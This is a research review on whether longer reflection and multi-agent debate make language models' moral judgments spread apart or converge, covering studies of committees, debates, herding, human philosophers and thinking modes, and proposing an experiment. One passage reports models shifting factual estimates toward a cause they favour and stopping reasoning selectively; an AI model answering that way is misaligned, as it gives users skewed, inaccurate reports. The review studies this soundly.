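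Shimao and colleagues shortened the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3 in four scenarios, and the slope fell in all of them. They also cut it to 1 in two scenarios, and the slope fell in both. They suggest that agents carry small differences forward by repeatedly reusing old arguments. This fits the word-level experiments, in which runs stayed identical when a medium-sized window excluded the altered prompt. But the slope measures only growth after round 3, so a lower slope could also mean that the committees had already separated in the first two rounds.

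Shimao and colleagues call their slopes "operational instability indices" and don't present them as proof of chaos in the strict mathematical sense. They also don't claim that all committees are unstable. They consider the commercial reruns weaker evidence than the self-hosted runs that small differences grow, because identical prompts already produce different discussions in the commercial runs.

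### Debates that return to the same region

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides evidence for settling. Ko and Geiping had two copies of one model debate a controversial social or policy topic for twenty turns, with one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They covered twenty topics and converted every reply into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic to remove differences due to the subject.

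Each debate was between two copies of the same model. Debates by different models began close together, then moved apart, each toward a region typical of its model. The same happened when both copies were given the neutral role of discussant. The researchers repeated selected debates three times with different random draws, and the repeats ended in similar regions. They call these regions "attractor-like", a suitably cautious term because the debates lasted at most twenty turns.

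One of their measures is weaker evidence of distinct regions than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. They read a score above 1 as separation, but the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the first set's spread around its centre, plus the second set's, plus the squared distance between the centres. The eight models score from 1.50 to 4.08. Two equally wide sets that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the models score less than that. For those four, the rival's centre is closer to the model's centre than the model's own endpoints typically are. The case for distinct regions therefore depends on other evidence, such as the plotted paths and the repeated debates.

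An embedding also reflects much more than a moral or political stance. Ko and Geiping had another model score each reply for conversational traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.331, and the next model scored 0.116. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, scored 0.837 for agreement, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.123. Two runs on the broken promise could end in the same region because both praise the other speaker, even if one concludes that the promise binds and the other that it has lapsed.

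Ko and Geiping measured stance separately, by having each agent fill in a 1-to-5 questionnaire after every turn. Without assigned roles, models settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive of the statements and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. When different models debated, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutrality in both roles. Grok's debates became similar as texts while the stances stayed apart, so a spread curve would have shown convergence if drawn from embeddings but not if drawn from ratings. Ko and Geiping conclude that the regions reflect broad ways of talking, and that stance is only one part of these. They plot average paths turn by turn, but their main statistics compare endpoints, not the distance between repeated runs at each turn.

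Language models also settled into patterns in two earlier cases. A model that repeatedly paraphrases a text ends up alternating between two versions. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely with each other, over 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words.

### Where a committee comes to rest

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that a committee of language models can become more confident than any of its members was at the start, which could not happen if the agents simply averaged their opinions. The task was medical diagnosis, not moral judgment. Three agents were arranged in a ring, and over five rounds each saw its own last answer and one neighbour's. In one run, the probability that the committee gave to the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any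 agent's starting probability.

They explain this with a hidden *anchor*, a position that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbour says:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α(xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − β(xᵢ(k) − bᵢ).

Here xᵢ(k) is the agent's list of probabilities after round k, xⱼ(k) is its neighbour's, bᵢ is the anchor, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. The agents' final opinions lay within the range spanned by the anchors in 74 percent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 74 percent with Qwen3-32B and 60 percent with gpt-oss-20b. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers estimated the anchors from the recorded discussions in the same runs.

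Predicting a rerun left out of the estimate is a harder test. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44 percent of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with about 5 percent for simple averaging. For Qwen, the anchor model did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did worse than always guessing the average change. Pokharel and Dantu say that their positive result comes from one model.

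The researchers don't say so, but the rule implies that different starting opinions would soon stop mattering if two committees had the same anchors and every agent had the same β. The neighbour terms cancel in each committee's average, because each agent in the ring is also some other agent's neighbour, so the gap between the two averages is multiplied by 1 − β in each round. With the typical estimate of 0.34 for β, 66 percent of the gap is left after one round and 13 percent after five. A rewording could keep the committees apart only by moving the anchors, and the gap would then level off at the distance between the two sets of anchors. The researchers report how far probabilities range within a run, but not how far apart the reruns are in each round.

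### Populations that follow an early lead

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared whole populations of agents on a task even further from ethics, recommending songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents acted one after another, and in some populations each saw how many times earlier agents had recommended each song. For each of 13 models, the researchers created eight populations of 720 agents that saw these counts with the titles in random order, and eight more that saw the titles ranked by count. Another 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts.

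A run here is a population, and its length is the number of agents who have chosen. The researchers measure "unpredictability" as the difference in a song's share of recommendations between two populations, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight populations. This is D with a different choice of distance. Unpredictability was close to zero when agents chose independently, and much larger for every model when agents could see the counts. A song's share among the first thirty agents also predicted its later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of 13 models with the random order and for all 13 with the ranked list.

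Hashemi and colleagues split each population's recommendations into two halves and compared each half with the ranking by independent agents, rather than plotting unpredictability against length. In an earlier experiment with human listeners, the second half matched the independent ranking better than the first in 15 of 16 populations. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 when people saw only the download counts, and from 0.575 to 0.660 when the songs were also ranked. With language models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under the ranked list. The human experiment used real audio and downloads, so the contrast may partly reflect the different tasks. Hashemi and colleagues say that their populations might have corrected themselves over a longer sequence.

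A textbook example shows how such populations can diverge early and then stay apart. An urn holds one red and one white ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red in each urn eventually settles at a level that depends on the early draws. The average difference between two urns is 0.17 after one draw, 0.30 after ten and 0.33 after a hundred. The same could happen in reflection if the first few considerations determine which ones a reasoner looks for next.

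### Discussions with moral content

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate in pairs about 1,000 disputes. The disputes were those that had most divided commenters on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each round, both models gave a verdict at the same time and then read each other's reasons. The debate ended when they agreed or after four rounds.

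Disagreement fell in every pairing of models. Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 33.9 percent of the disputes after the first round and on 9.4 percent at the end. Disagreement between GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell from 46.4 to 17.4 percent. Much of this agreement came from one model yielding to the other. In the debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6 percent of cases, while Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2 percent.

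Agreement between two debaters doesn't show that spread, in the sense of D(T), is shrinking. The debaters read each other's reasons and so belong to one run, and another run of the same debate might reach a different verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, so they can't report spread between reruns, and they warn that individual disputes might come out differently. The debates also stop when the models agree, so those that reach round 4 were the hardest to settle.

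They did vary the speaking order, which ought not to matter. When the models took turns and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90 percent of debates. When GPT-4.1 went first, the two agreed in the first round only 40 percent of the time. With all three models in the debate, nearly every dispute ended in agreement, but the verdict depended on the order. If GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, they cleared the person who had asked in over 70 percent of disputes, an effect that disappeared when Claude spoke second.

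The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how each system chose its verdicts. GPT-4.1's estimated odds of giving a verdict were about eight times higher if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and rose about ninefold for each other speaker who had already given it in the current round. The same language model can therefore be the participant least likely to change its verdict when all answer at once and most likely to when they take turns. A growth rate measured in such debates would depend on the rules of discussion at least as much as on the moral reasoning.

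*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compares six models' judgments of moral dilemmas when alone and when in pairs or trios of copies that discussed each dilemma for six rounds. The groups were more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of several. When the agent in the dilemma harmed someone directly, the odds of a rating above any given point on the 7-point scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. For indirect harm, the difference was not statistically significant.

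In a sample discussion, two agents consider a dilemma in which an enemy doctor forces a parent to choose which of two children will die, or else lose both. Their ratings of the choice's acceptability are, in order, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Both agents finish above both opening ratings, as the diagnostic committees did, which averaging cannot produce. But the researchers compare average ratings, which can shift without any change in spread. If every repetition moved from 2 to 5, the average would rise by three points while D stayed at zero. They repeated each trial three times, which would give only three distances per dilemma even if someone plotted them by round.

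### How runs can separate and still settle

Shimao and colleagues found that runs separate, while Ko and Geiping found that runs return to the same place. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies' measurements have little in common, as the table shows.

| Study | What varies between runs | What the researchers mainly compare | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimao and colleagues | Wording, or only chance | Committees' preferences at every round | 20 rounds |
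| Ko and Geiping | Topic, model, or only chance | Texts at the last turn | 20 turns |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Case, model, or only chance | Opinions with fitted anchors | 5 rounds |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Only chance, within each condition | Songs' shares of all recommendations | 720 agents |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Models and speaking order | Verdicts within each debate | Up to 4 rounds |
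| *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* | Alone or in a group | Average ratings | 6 rounds |

A model's runs can move apart while staying inside its region. Suppose that one model's twenty runs on the broken promise start evenly spaced between 49 and 51, and that ten end at 45 and ten at 55. Spread rises more than sevenfold, from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If another model's runs all end between 75 and 85, each model still returns to its own region every time. The first model's runs would therefore fit both groups' findings. Ko and Geiping's regions are also wide, because they contain a model's debates on all twenty topics.

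The two studies may also measure different parts of a run. A model can return to its usual style of argument in every debate while its preference among three policies depends on the wording of the question. The spread of embeddings would then shrink or stay the same while the spread of preferences grew.

Settling can even cause spread to grow. The herding populations differ because each can settle on its own favourite songs. The three-way moral debates nearly all ended in agreement, but the verdicts shifted with the speaking order. If Shimao and colleagues' committees settle in this way, their spread should level off once every committee has settled, and a twenty-round fit might cover only the period of growth. None of the six studies tests this directly by following reworded runs on a moral question until both the ratings and the arguments stop changing.

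### Small and ageing models

The clearest evidence that the spread grows comes from a 2024 model with seven billion parameters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen give a reason to doubt that larger models behave the same way. In their debates, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed to agree with its partner in 28 to 31 percent of disputes, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the seventy-billion-parameter version. The smaller version also changed its verdict more often than any other model. Small models may therefore keep changing their verdicts where larger ones would settle on one.

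Hashemi and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 models. The higher a model scored on an index of general ability, the less social influence increased its unpredictability, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both they and Shimao and colleagues used, is among the most recent models in any of these studies. Sachdeva and van Nuenen call their three models outdated, and laboratories have since released stronger systems than any of those tested. However, greater ability may not be enough, because the more capable models in the herding study followed the crowd less but still did not reliably correct an early mistake.

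## Does more thinking narrow or widen moral judgments in people and in language models?

When agents discuss a question, their conclusions depend partly on who speaks and in what order, so discussions are poor evidence about one reasoner who thinks for longer alone. Psychologists have tested the effect of longer thinking in people, and computer scientists have tested it in single models, but most of their experiments compare only two or three amounts of thinking, too few to trace how the spread changes with length. In the earlier example of ratings and unweighed considerations, the gap between two runs grows and then shrinks. An experimenter who compared one round with five would conclude that reflection drives runs apart, and one who compared five with twenty would conclude the opposite.

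Many of these experiments also measure only the average answer, which can move a long way while spread stays the same.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of moral cases shifted the judgments of philosophers and two comparison groups by similar amounts, though philosophers' years of moral reflection might have made them harder to sway. On one set of cases, the shift was from 54 to 73 percent for philosophers and from 50 to 75 percent for those with a doctorate in ethics, according to Schwitzgebel (2011) in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*.

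However, these people chose to study philosophy, and people who do so may differ from other academics to begin with. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore also varied the amount of reflection experimentally. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was to flip a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either to push a hiker into its path or to pull a lever that drops someone there.

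A random half of the participants were told to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The instructions doubled the median response time on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds.

Participants gave flipping the switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after pushing or dropping. Neither philosophical training nor the instructions to reflect measurably reduced this difference. The experiment had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a halving of the order effect, but less than a 25 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. It therefore rules out a large benefit from another 49 seconds of thought, but not a small one.

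Someone who rates the switch case second has already considered the pushing case, which might be a good reason to rate the switch differently. Checking whether each person rated the two cases the same avoids this problem, because by the end everyone has read both. Of the people who saw the switch first, 24 percent gave flipping it and pushing the hiker the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who saw pushing first.

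Reflection changed the participants' views but barely changed how much they disagreed with each other. In the control group, 54 percent gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 39 percent of those with instructions to reflect. The chance that two people picked at random from the same group would disagree about whether the cases deserve the same rating was 50 percent without the instructions and 48 percent with them.

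The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, one that would certainly save some of the people at risk and one that might save all of them or nobody. Some read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", but the numbers were equivalent. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the risky response under the first wording and 79 percent under the second. Two philosophers would therefore disagree 33 to 44 percent of the time if they had read the same wording, and about 60 percent of the time if they had read different ones. Instructions to reflect and to think about other ways of describing the case did not detectably reduce the effect of wording either.

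One objection is that the wordings differ in meaning, since "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then respond to each wording the same way whether they see it first or second. But when participants read about a second disaster with the opposite wording, their choices moved toward those the first wording had encouraged. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also think experts would be more likely to know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

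The philosophers who had thought most about such cases were no less sensitive to their order. Among the 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two boxcar cases the same when the switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. The figures for other philosophers were 42 and 52 percent. The larger shift among the specialists could be chance, particularly as the researchers compared many subgroups. Philosophers who reported a stable opinion beforehand were also no less sensitive to order.

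It is less clear whether the order of cases later affects the principles people endorse. In the 2012 experiment, 62 percent of philosophers who saw the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Among those who saw the other order, 46 percent did. In the 2015 experiment the shares were 62 and 59 percent, a difference well within chance. The question matters for longer reflection because a principle that someone adopts early will influence her verdicts on later cases.

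### Arguments, reasons and second answers

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) found that people needed time to tell a strong moral argument from a weak one. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two attempts to replicate this with Czech students. The students read about consensual sex between adult siblings and then either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some had two minutes to reflect before rating it and others had no extra time. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger for those who had time to reflect.

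Readers of the strong argument and readers of the weak one should end up further apart if they think carefully, because the quality of an argument ought to matter. So even if the original effect had appeared, it would not show that reflection magnifies trivial differences. The average difference between these two groups is separate from the spread among people who read the same argument in slightly different words, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

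*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) also reports averages. It found that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. They could have become more alike if those who had paid least attention to norms changed most, or less alike if the change came mainly from people who already cared about norms.

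A *two-response* experiment follows individuals more closely by having participants answer a moral question quickly, then think for as long as they like and answer again. In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) tested the theory that people who accept harming one person to benefit several first have an intuition against it, which they then correct. Their work adds to growing evidence that people do not take longer to accept such harm than to reject it.

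The share of first answers that survive deliberation measures how often answers change, but it does not determine their spread. Suppose 100 people split evenly over whether a promise to a dead friend still binds, and 20 of them change their minds after thinking, so 80 percent of first answers survive. If ten people switch in each direction, the chance that two people disagree is still about 50 percent. If all 20 switch the same way, the split becomes 70 to 30 and that chance falls to about 42 percent.

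Interpreting any of these figures also requires knowing how often people change their own answers when asked again. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked each participant about each case once, so the disagreement among philosophers who read the same wording combines settled differences of opinion with day-to-day changes in each person's answers. A retest would separate the two by putting the same case to the same people after they had time to forget their first answers. If philosophers changed their answers to the disaster question in 30 percent of retests, day-to-day variation would account for most of the 33 to 44 percent disagreement, but if they did so in 5 percent, it would account for little.

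### Models with and without a thinking mode

Most language model providers now let users turn on a *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with reasoning off or at its minimum and three times with a light reasoning setting. Each time, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical theory behind it.

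The scenarios included ten pairs with the same content in different words and ten sets of three that differed in a personal detail, such as someone's race, age or occupation. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed with the wording or the personal detail, with the figure for instant answers first.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Scenarios where thinking changed the verdict | Reworded pairs with different verdicts | Sets of three with different verdicts |
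|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 1, then 1 | 2, then 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 0, then 1 | 3, then 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 |

Across all five models, rewording changed the verdict in 2 of 50 pairs without thinking and 4 of 50 with it. Changing a personal detail did so in 9 of 50 sets without thinking and 5 of 50 with it. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Madur emphasizes the drop for personal details, although some of those details, such as a criminal record, might reasonably affect a verdict in some scenarios. It is clearer that rewording rarely changed the verdict in either mode, so thinking could not have reduced those changes much.

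These pairs come closer to measuring D(T) on moral verdicts than the studies of people, because they hold the reasoner fixed and change only the wording. But they cover only two lengths of reasoning, and the second differs greatly between models. Qwen used 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude. For Gemini, the comparison was between very little thinking and slightly more, because the service offered no way to turn reasoning off.

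Random variation also contributed to the changes of verdict between modes, which ranged from 1 to 9 percent. A model's three answers to the same scenario in the same mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model were equally likely to give either verdict on nine scenarios, its three answers would differ on about seven of them, and rerunning the same mode would change the majority verdict on four or five. A change of 6 percent is therefore not far above what reruns alone could produce. Comparing two sets of instant answers would have measured this variation.

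Thinking changed the ethical theory a model named in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict. The named theory was also noisier than the verdict, varying between repeated runs on 4 to 22 scenarios. Even so, two runs with the same verdict may have different reasons for it.

Madur also compared the models with one another. Without thinking, at least one model dissented from the rest on 21 of the 100 scenarios. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without thinking, and 6.7 agreed with it. This suggests that reasoning brings different reasoners together on hard questions, but some of the rise would have appeared in a second set of instant answers too, because these were the scenarios where the first set had happened to disagree. The models had agreed unanimously on the other 79 scenarios, so disagreement there could only rise,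 and with thinking one model broke away in four of them. Across all 100 scenarios, disagreement fell slightly, from about 97 of 1,000 pairs of verdicts without thinking to about 85 with it. Madur does not claim that the narrowing on hard scenarios would survive a correction for the number of comparisons.

### The same values in short and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared more lengths but asked a different question. They tested ten small models from five families, in versions before and after the training that adapts a model to human preferences. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas. From 1,360 choices, the researchers inferred how strongly it favoured each of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values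 it preferred most. The researchers treated a value as stronger the earlier it tended to appear.

The values a model favoured in short answers correlated only weakly with those it favoured in long answers. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with lists of 5, most clearly on everyday dilemmas. Training on human preferences modestly improved the agreement.

A weak correlation between lengths can indicate that a model's values change with length, but it is compatible with any spread. Every run might produce the same ranking of values at 5 arguments and a different shared ranking at 20, in which case the correlation would be weak and D would be zero at both lengths. Noise could also produce a weak correlation. If two reruns at the same length have a correlation of 0.5, runs at different lengths will have a correlation of about 0.5 even if length makes no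 difference. The short and long formats also measure values differently, one from choices and the other from the order of arguments.

Nair and Wang measured agreement between reruns for lists of ten arguments. They sampled ten responses to each question and correlated the rankings in every pair of responses. This gives roughly the noise floor at one answer length. The rankings were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation. Repeating this at each answer length, and with reworded questions, would have measured how the spread of moral judgments changes with length.

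### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured inconsistency across many lengths of reasoning, mostly on questions unrelated to morality. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from run to run, such as always picking the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes. They then calculated the share of the total error due to variance.

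Variance's share of the total error can rise even as the answers draw closer together. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 60, and a model's answers average 57 with a variance of 3. The squared bias is 9, so the total error is 12, and variance makes up 25 percent of it. If longer reasoning moves the average to 59 and cuts the variance to 1, the total error falls to 2, and variance makes up 50 percent of it. The share doubles even though the answers are about 1.7 times closer together.

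When a question has no agreed answer, as with the broken promise, nobody can calculate the bias, so the share has no meaning. The variance is still meaningful because it is half the average squared distance between two runs.

Most of the tasks did have agreed answers. They covered science, general knowledge, software repair and a model's attitudes to risks from advanced AI. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions probably take more reasoning and also produce more scattered mistakes, so this does not show that reasoning causes the scatter.

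To remove differences between questions, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them into those that happened to reason for longer than the median and those that reasoned for less. The variance share was substantially higher in the longer half, on both science questions and software repair, while accuracy was about the same in both halves.

With a larger reasoning budget, however, accuracy on the science questions improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So the study found that inconsistency rises with the amount of reasoning models happen to use and tends to fall a little with the amount researchers allow, though the first effect was much larger. Researchers control only the budget, which determines the length of reasoning loosely, because a model may leave most of a large budget unused.

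Some of the open-ended tasks come closer to moral reflection. The researchers asked models about AI risks without offering any options, then measured the variance of the answers' embeddings. The variance rose strongly with the average length of reasoning. This is spread in the sense of D(T), although the distances are between texts, the comparison is between different questions, and a model's stated attitude to AI risk is only sometimes a moral conclusion.

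Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger reasoning budget helps because it gives a model room to backtrack and correct its errors. They compare this with averaging several separate answers. On the science questions, the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging 16 answers cut the variance to a sixteenth and the typical distance between results to a quarter. If each round of moral reflection worked like one more independent opinion, spread would fall as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

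### When the reasoner decides when to stop

An experiment on a simpler kind of question shows how misleading self-chosen length can be. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to make rough estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that he and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In other prompts the causes were swapped. The threshold was the median of the model's estimates when donations weren't mentioned, so a model that ignored the donations would land on the good side half of the time.

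A preference for good causes affected most models' answers about the number of giraffe spots, even though that number isn't a moral conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the good side about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 percent of the time. The researchers subtract 50 percent from this share and double the result, which gives a bias of about 0.8 for the first three models and 0.16 for GPT-5.6.

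Betley and colleagues then sorted each model's runs into five groups by the length of its reasoning. In most models, the groups with longer reasoning had less bias. The longer reasoning may not have caused the difference, because models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. The researchers suggest that models may keep revising estimates on the bad side and stop sooner when an estimate is on the good side.

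Suppose half of a model's first estimates fall on the good side and half on the bad side. The model stops after a good first estimate. After a bad one, it makes a second estimate, which is equally likely to fall on either side, and then stops. The short runs all end on the good side, so their bias is 1. Half of the long runs end there, so their bias is 0. If the model had always stopped after its first estimate, it would have had no bias, so the additional reasoning produced all of the bias, even though the long runs look unbiased.

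The recorded reasoning partly fits this picture. In Claude Opus 4.7, successive estimates within a run drifted up or down, whichever would help the good cause. Bias therefore grew as a run went on, even though longer runs were less biased than shorter ones. For models whose providers publish only a summary of the reasoning, the researchers had to use the length of the summary.

Claude models were also less biased at higher reasoning settings. The researchers chose these settings, so the difference cannot be explained by when individual runs happened to stop, and more reasoning may have helped these models. The plot of bias against length could not have shown that more reasoning helped.

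The same stopping rule can make disagreement seem to grow with longer reflection when it shrinks. Suppose 100 runs on the promise to the dead friend begin with 50 verdicts that it binds and 50 that it has lapsed. The reasoner would like to be free of the promise, so a run stops as soon as it concludes that the promise has lapsed. The other 50 runs continue, and half of them change their verdict. This leaves 75 verdicts that the promise has lapsed and 25 that it binds, so the share of pairs of runs that disagree falls from about 50 percent to about 38 percent. But someone who groups the finished runs by length finds no disagreement among the short ones and about 50 percent among the long ones.

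A similar habit may partly explain why Hägele and colleagues found longer runs to be more inconsistent. If a model stops early on a science question whenever it is confident of an answer, the short runs will tend to agree, and the runs in which it is unsure will go on longer. This does not require the model to prefer a particular answer.

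## What would an experiment need in order to tell the curves apart?

No study described so far has all the controls needed to separate noise, chaos, basins and convergence. Shimao and colleagues came closest, with exact reruns, twenty wordings and a reading in every round, but they didn't grade their rewordings by size and don't describe any runs from opposed starting points. A researcher could combine all these controls in one study of the promise to a dead friend, much as weather services start many forecasts from slightly different conditions.

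She needs to run a language model herself, because she has to set its random numbers and copy its transcripts. Each round of reflection works as in the opening example, but the model may use at most 500 tokens. It never writes a rating while it reflects, and she collects the ratings separately.

### The starting points

| Group | Starting point | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reruns | Original wording | 40 | Noise floor |
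| Small perturbation | 20 rewordings that move the first rating by about 0.05 points, each run twice | 40 | Growth from a tiny difference |
| Medium perturbation | 20 rewordings that move it by about 0.5 points, each run twice | 40 | Effect of the starting size |
| Large perturbation | 20 rewordings that move it by about 5 points, each run twice | 40 | Effect of the starting size |
| Unrelated starts | 20 different convictions about promises, each run twice | 40 | Yardstick for the plateau |

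She can measure such small shifts because the model gives a probability to every rating from 0 to 100 before it reflects, and the average weighted by these probabilities can move by a fraction of a point. She collects a few hundred rewordings that keep all the facts and picks those that move the average by the right amount. Two rewordings that move it equally may still lead the model to different considerations, so the sizes are only approximate.

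With only two sizes of perturbation, she could mistake another kind of growth for exponential growth. For example, *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) reanalysed experiments with a US weather forecasting model in which small errors grew faster than large ones. On a scale where errors level off at 1, an error of size E grew at a relative rate of about 0.1 × E^(−0.63) per day. By that law, an error that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 in 15.0 days, one that starts at 0.001 takes 15.7 days, and even an infinitely small error takes only 15.9 days.

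Suppose a gap between two moral runs takes 1.4 rounds to grow from 5 points to 10. If it grows exponentially at 0.5 per round, it takes 6.0 rounds to reach 10 from 0.5 points and 10.6 from 0.05, so each tenfold reduction in the starting gap adds 4.6 rounds. If it follows a law with the weather model's exponent, those times are 3.3 and 3.8 rounds. A researcher who tested only starting gaps of 5 and 0.5 points would see an added delay of 1.9 rounds and could mistake it for exponential growth at 1.2 per round. Testing 0.05 points as well would reveal the mistake, because the further reduction adds only 0.5 rounds rather than another 1.9.

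Each perturbed run reuses the random numbers of one identical rerun. For example, run 7 of the small-perturbation group shares its random draws with rerun 7 but not with rerun 8. The same runs therefore supply both pairs that share draws and pairs that don't.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to share random draws between runs. At each step, the computer adds a random number to the logarithm of every token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two runs that add the same number to the same token tend to pick the same word. Suppose one run chose "binds" when "binds" had a 60 percent chance and "lapsed" had 40. If the chances in its partner run are 70 and 30, the partner is certain to choose "binds" too. If they are 50 and 50, it chooses "binds" five times out of six, compared with half the time if the draws were separate. The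 researcher stores only the seeds that generate the random numbers, and she should use a new seed for every round so that an extra word in round 3 doesn't shift the random numbers used in round 4. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds a way to infer suitable random numbers from existing model-written text, which would let her pair new runs with old ones.

### The lengths

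She repeats all five groups with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds and tells the model the number in advance. The endpoints of these 1,200 runs give the assigned-length curve. The 200 runs with 32 rounds also give the within-run curve, because she can read their positions after every round. The whole study takes 12,600 rounds.

Testing lengths of reflection that double each time makes the growth laws much easier to distinguish. The earlier random walk with steps of 3 points has a spread of 3.4 points after one round, 9.6 after eight and 19.1 after thirty-two. The exponential curve that best fits the logarithms at all six lengths gives 5.0, 7.1 and 23.3. It is off by 22 to 49 percent at these three lengths, whereas the sampling error of D from forty independent runs is about 11 percent. In the earlier fit over rounds 3 to 20, the same two laws were almost indistinguishable.

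### Reading a position without changing it

A run that has stated a rating tends to stick to it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models kept to an earlier answer when it was shown to them as their own. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Models then changed answers in 33.2 percent of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden.

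The researcher should therefore take every rating from a copy of the transcript. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used this method on Qwen3 models, with questions that mostly had correct answers. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends it and made the model answer at once. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per run. Such flips would add reading noise to a spread curve.

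They also offer a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only after it has lasted a set number of sentences. The rule suits their purpose of stopping a model once its answer has settled, but it would hide real alternation between two views. The moral study can instead reduce the noise by recording the probability of every rating in the copy, rather than a single sampled answer.

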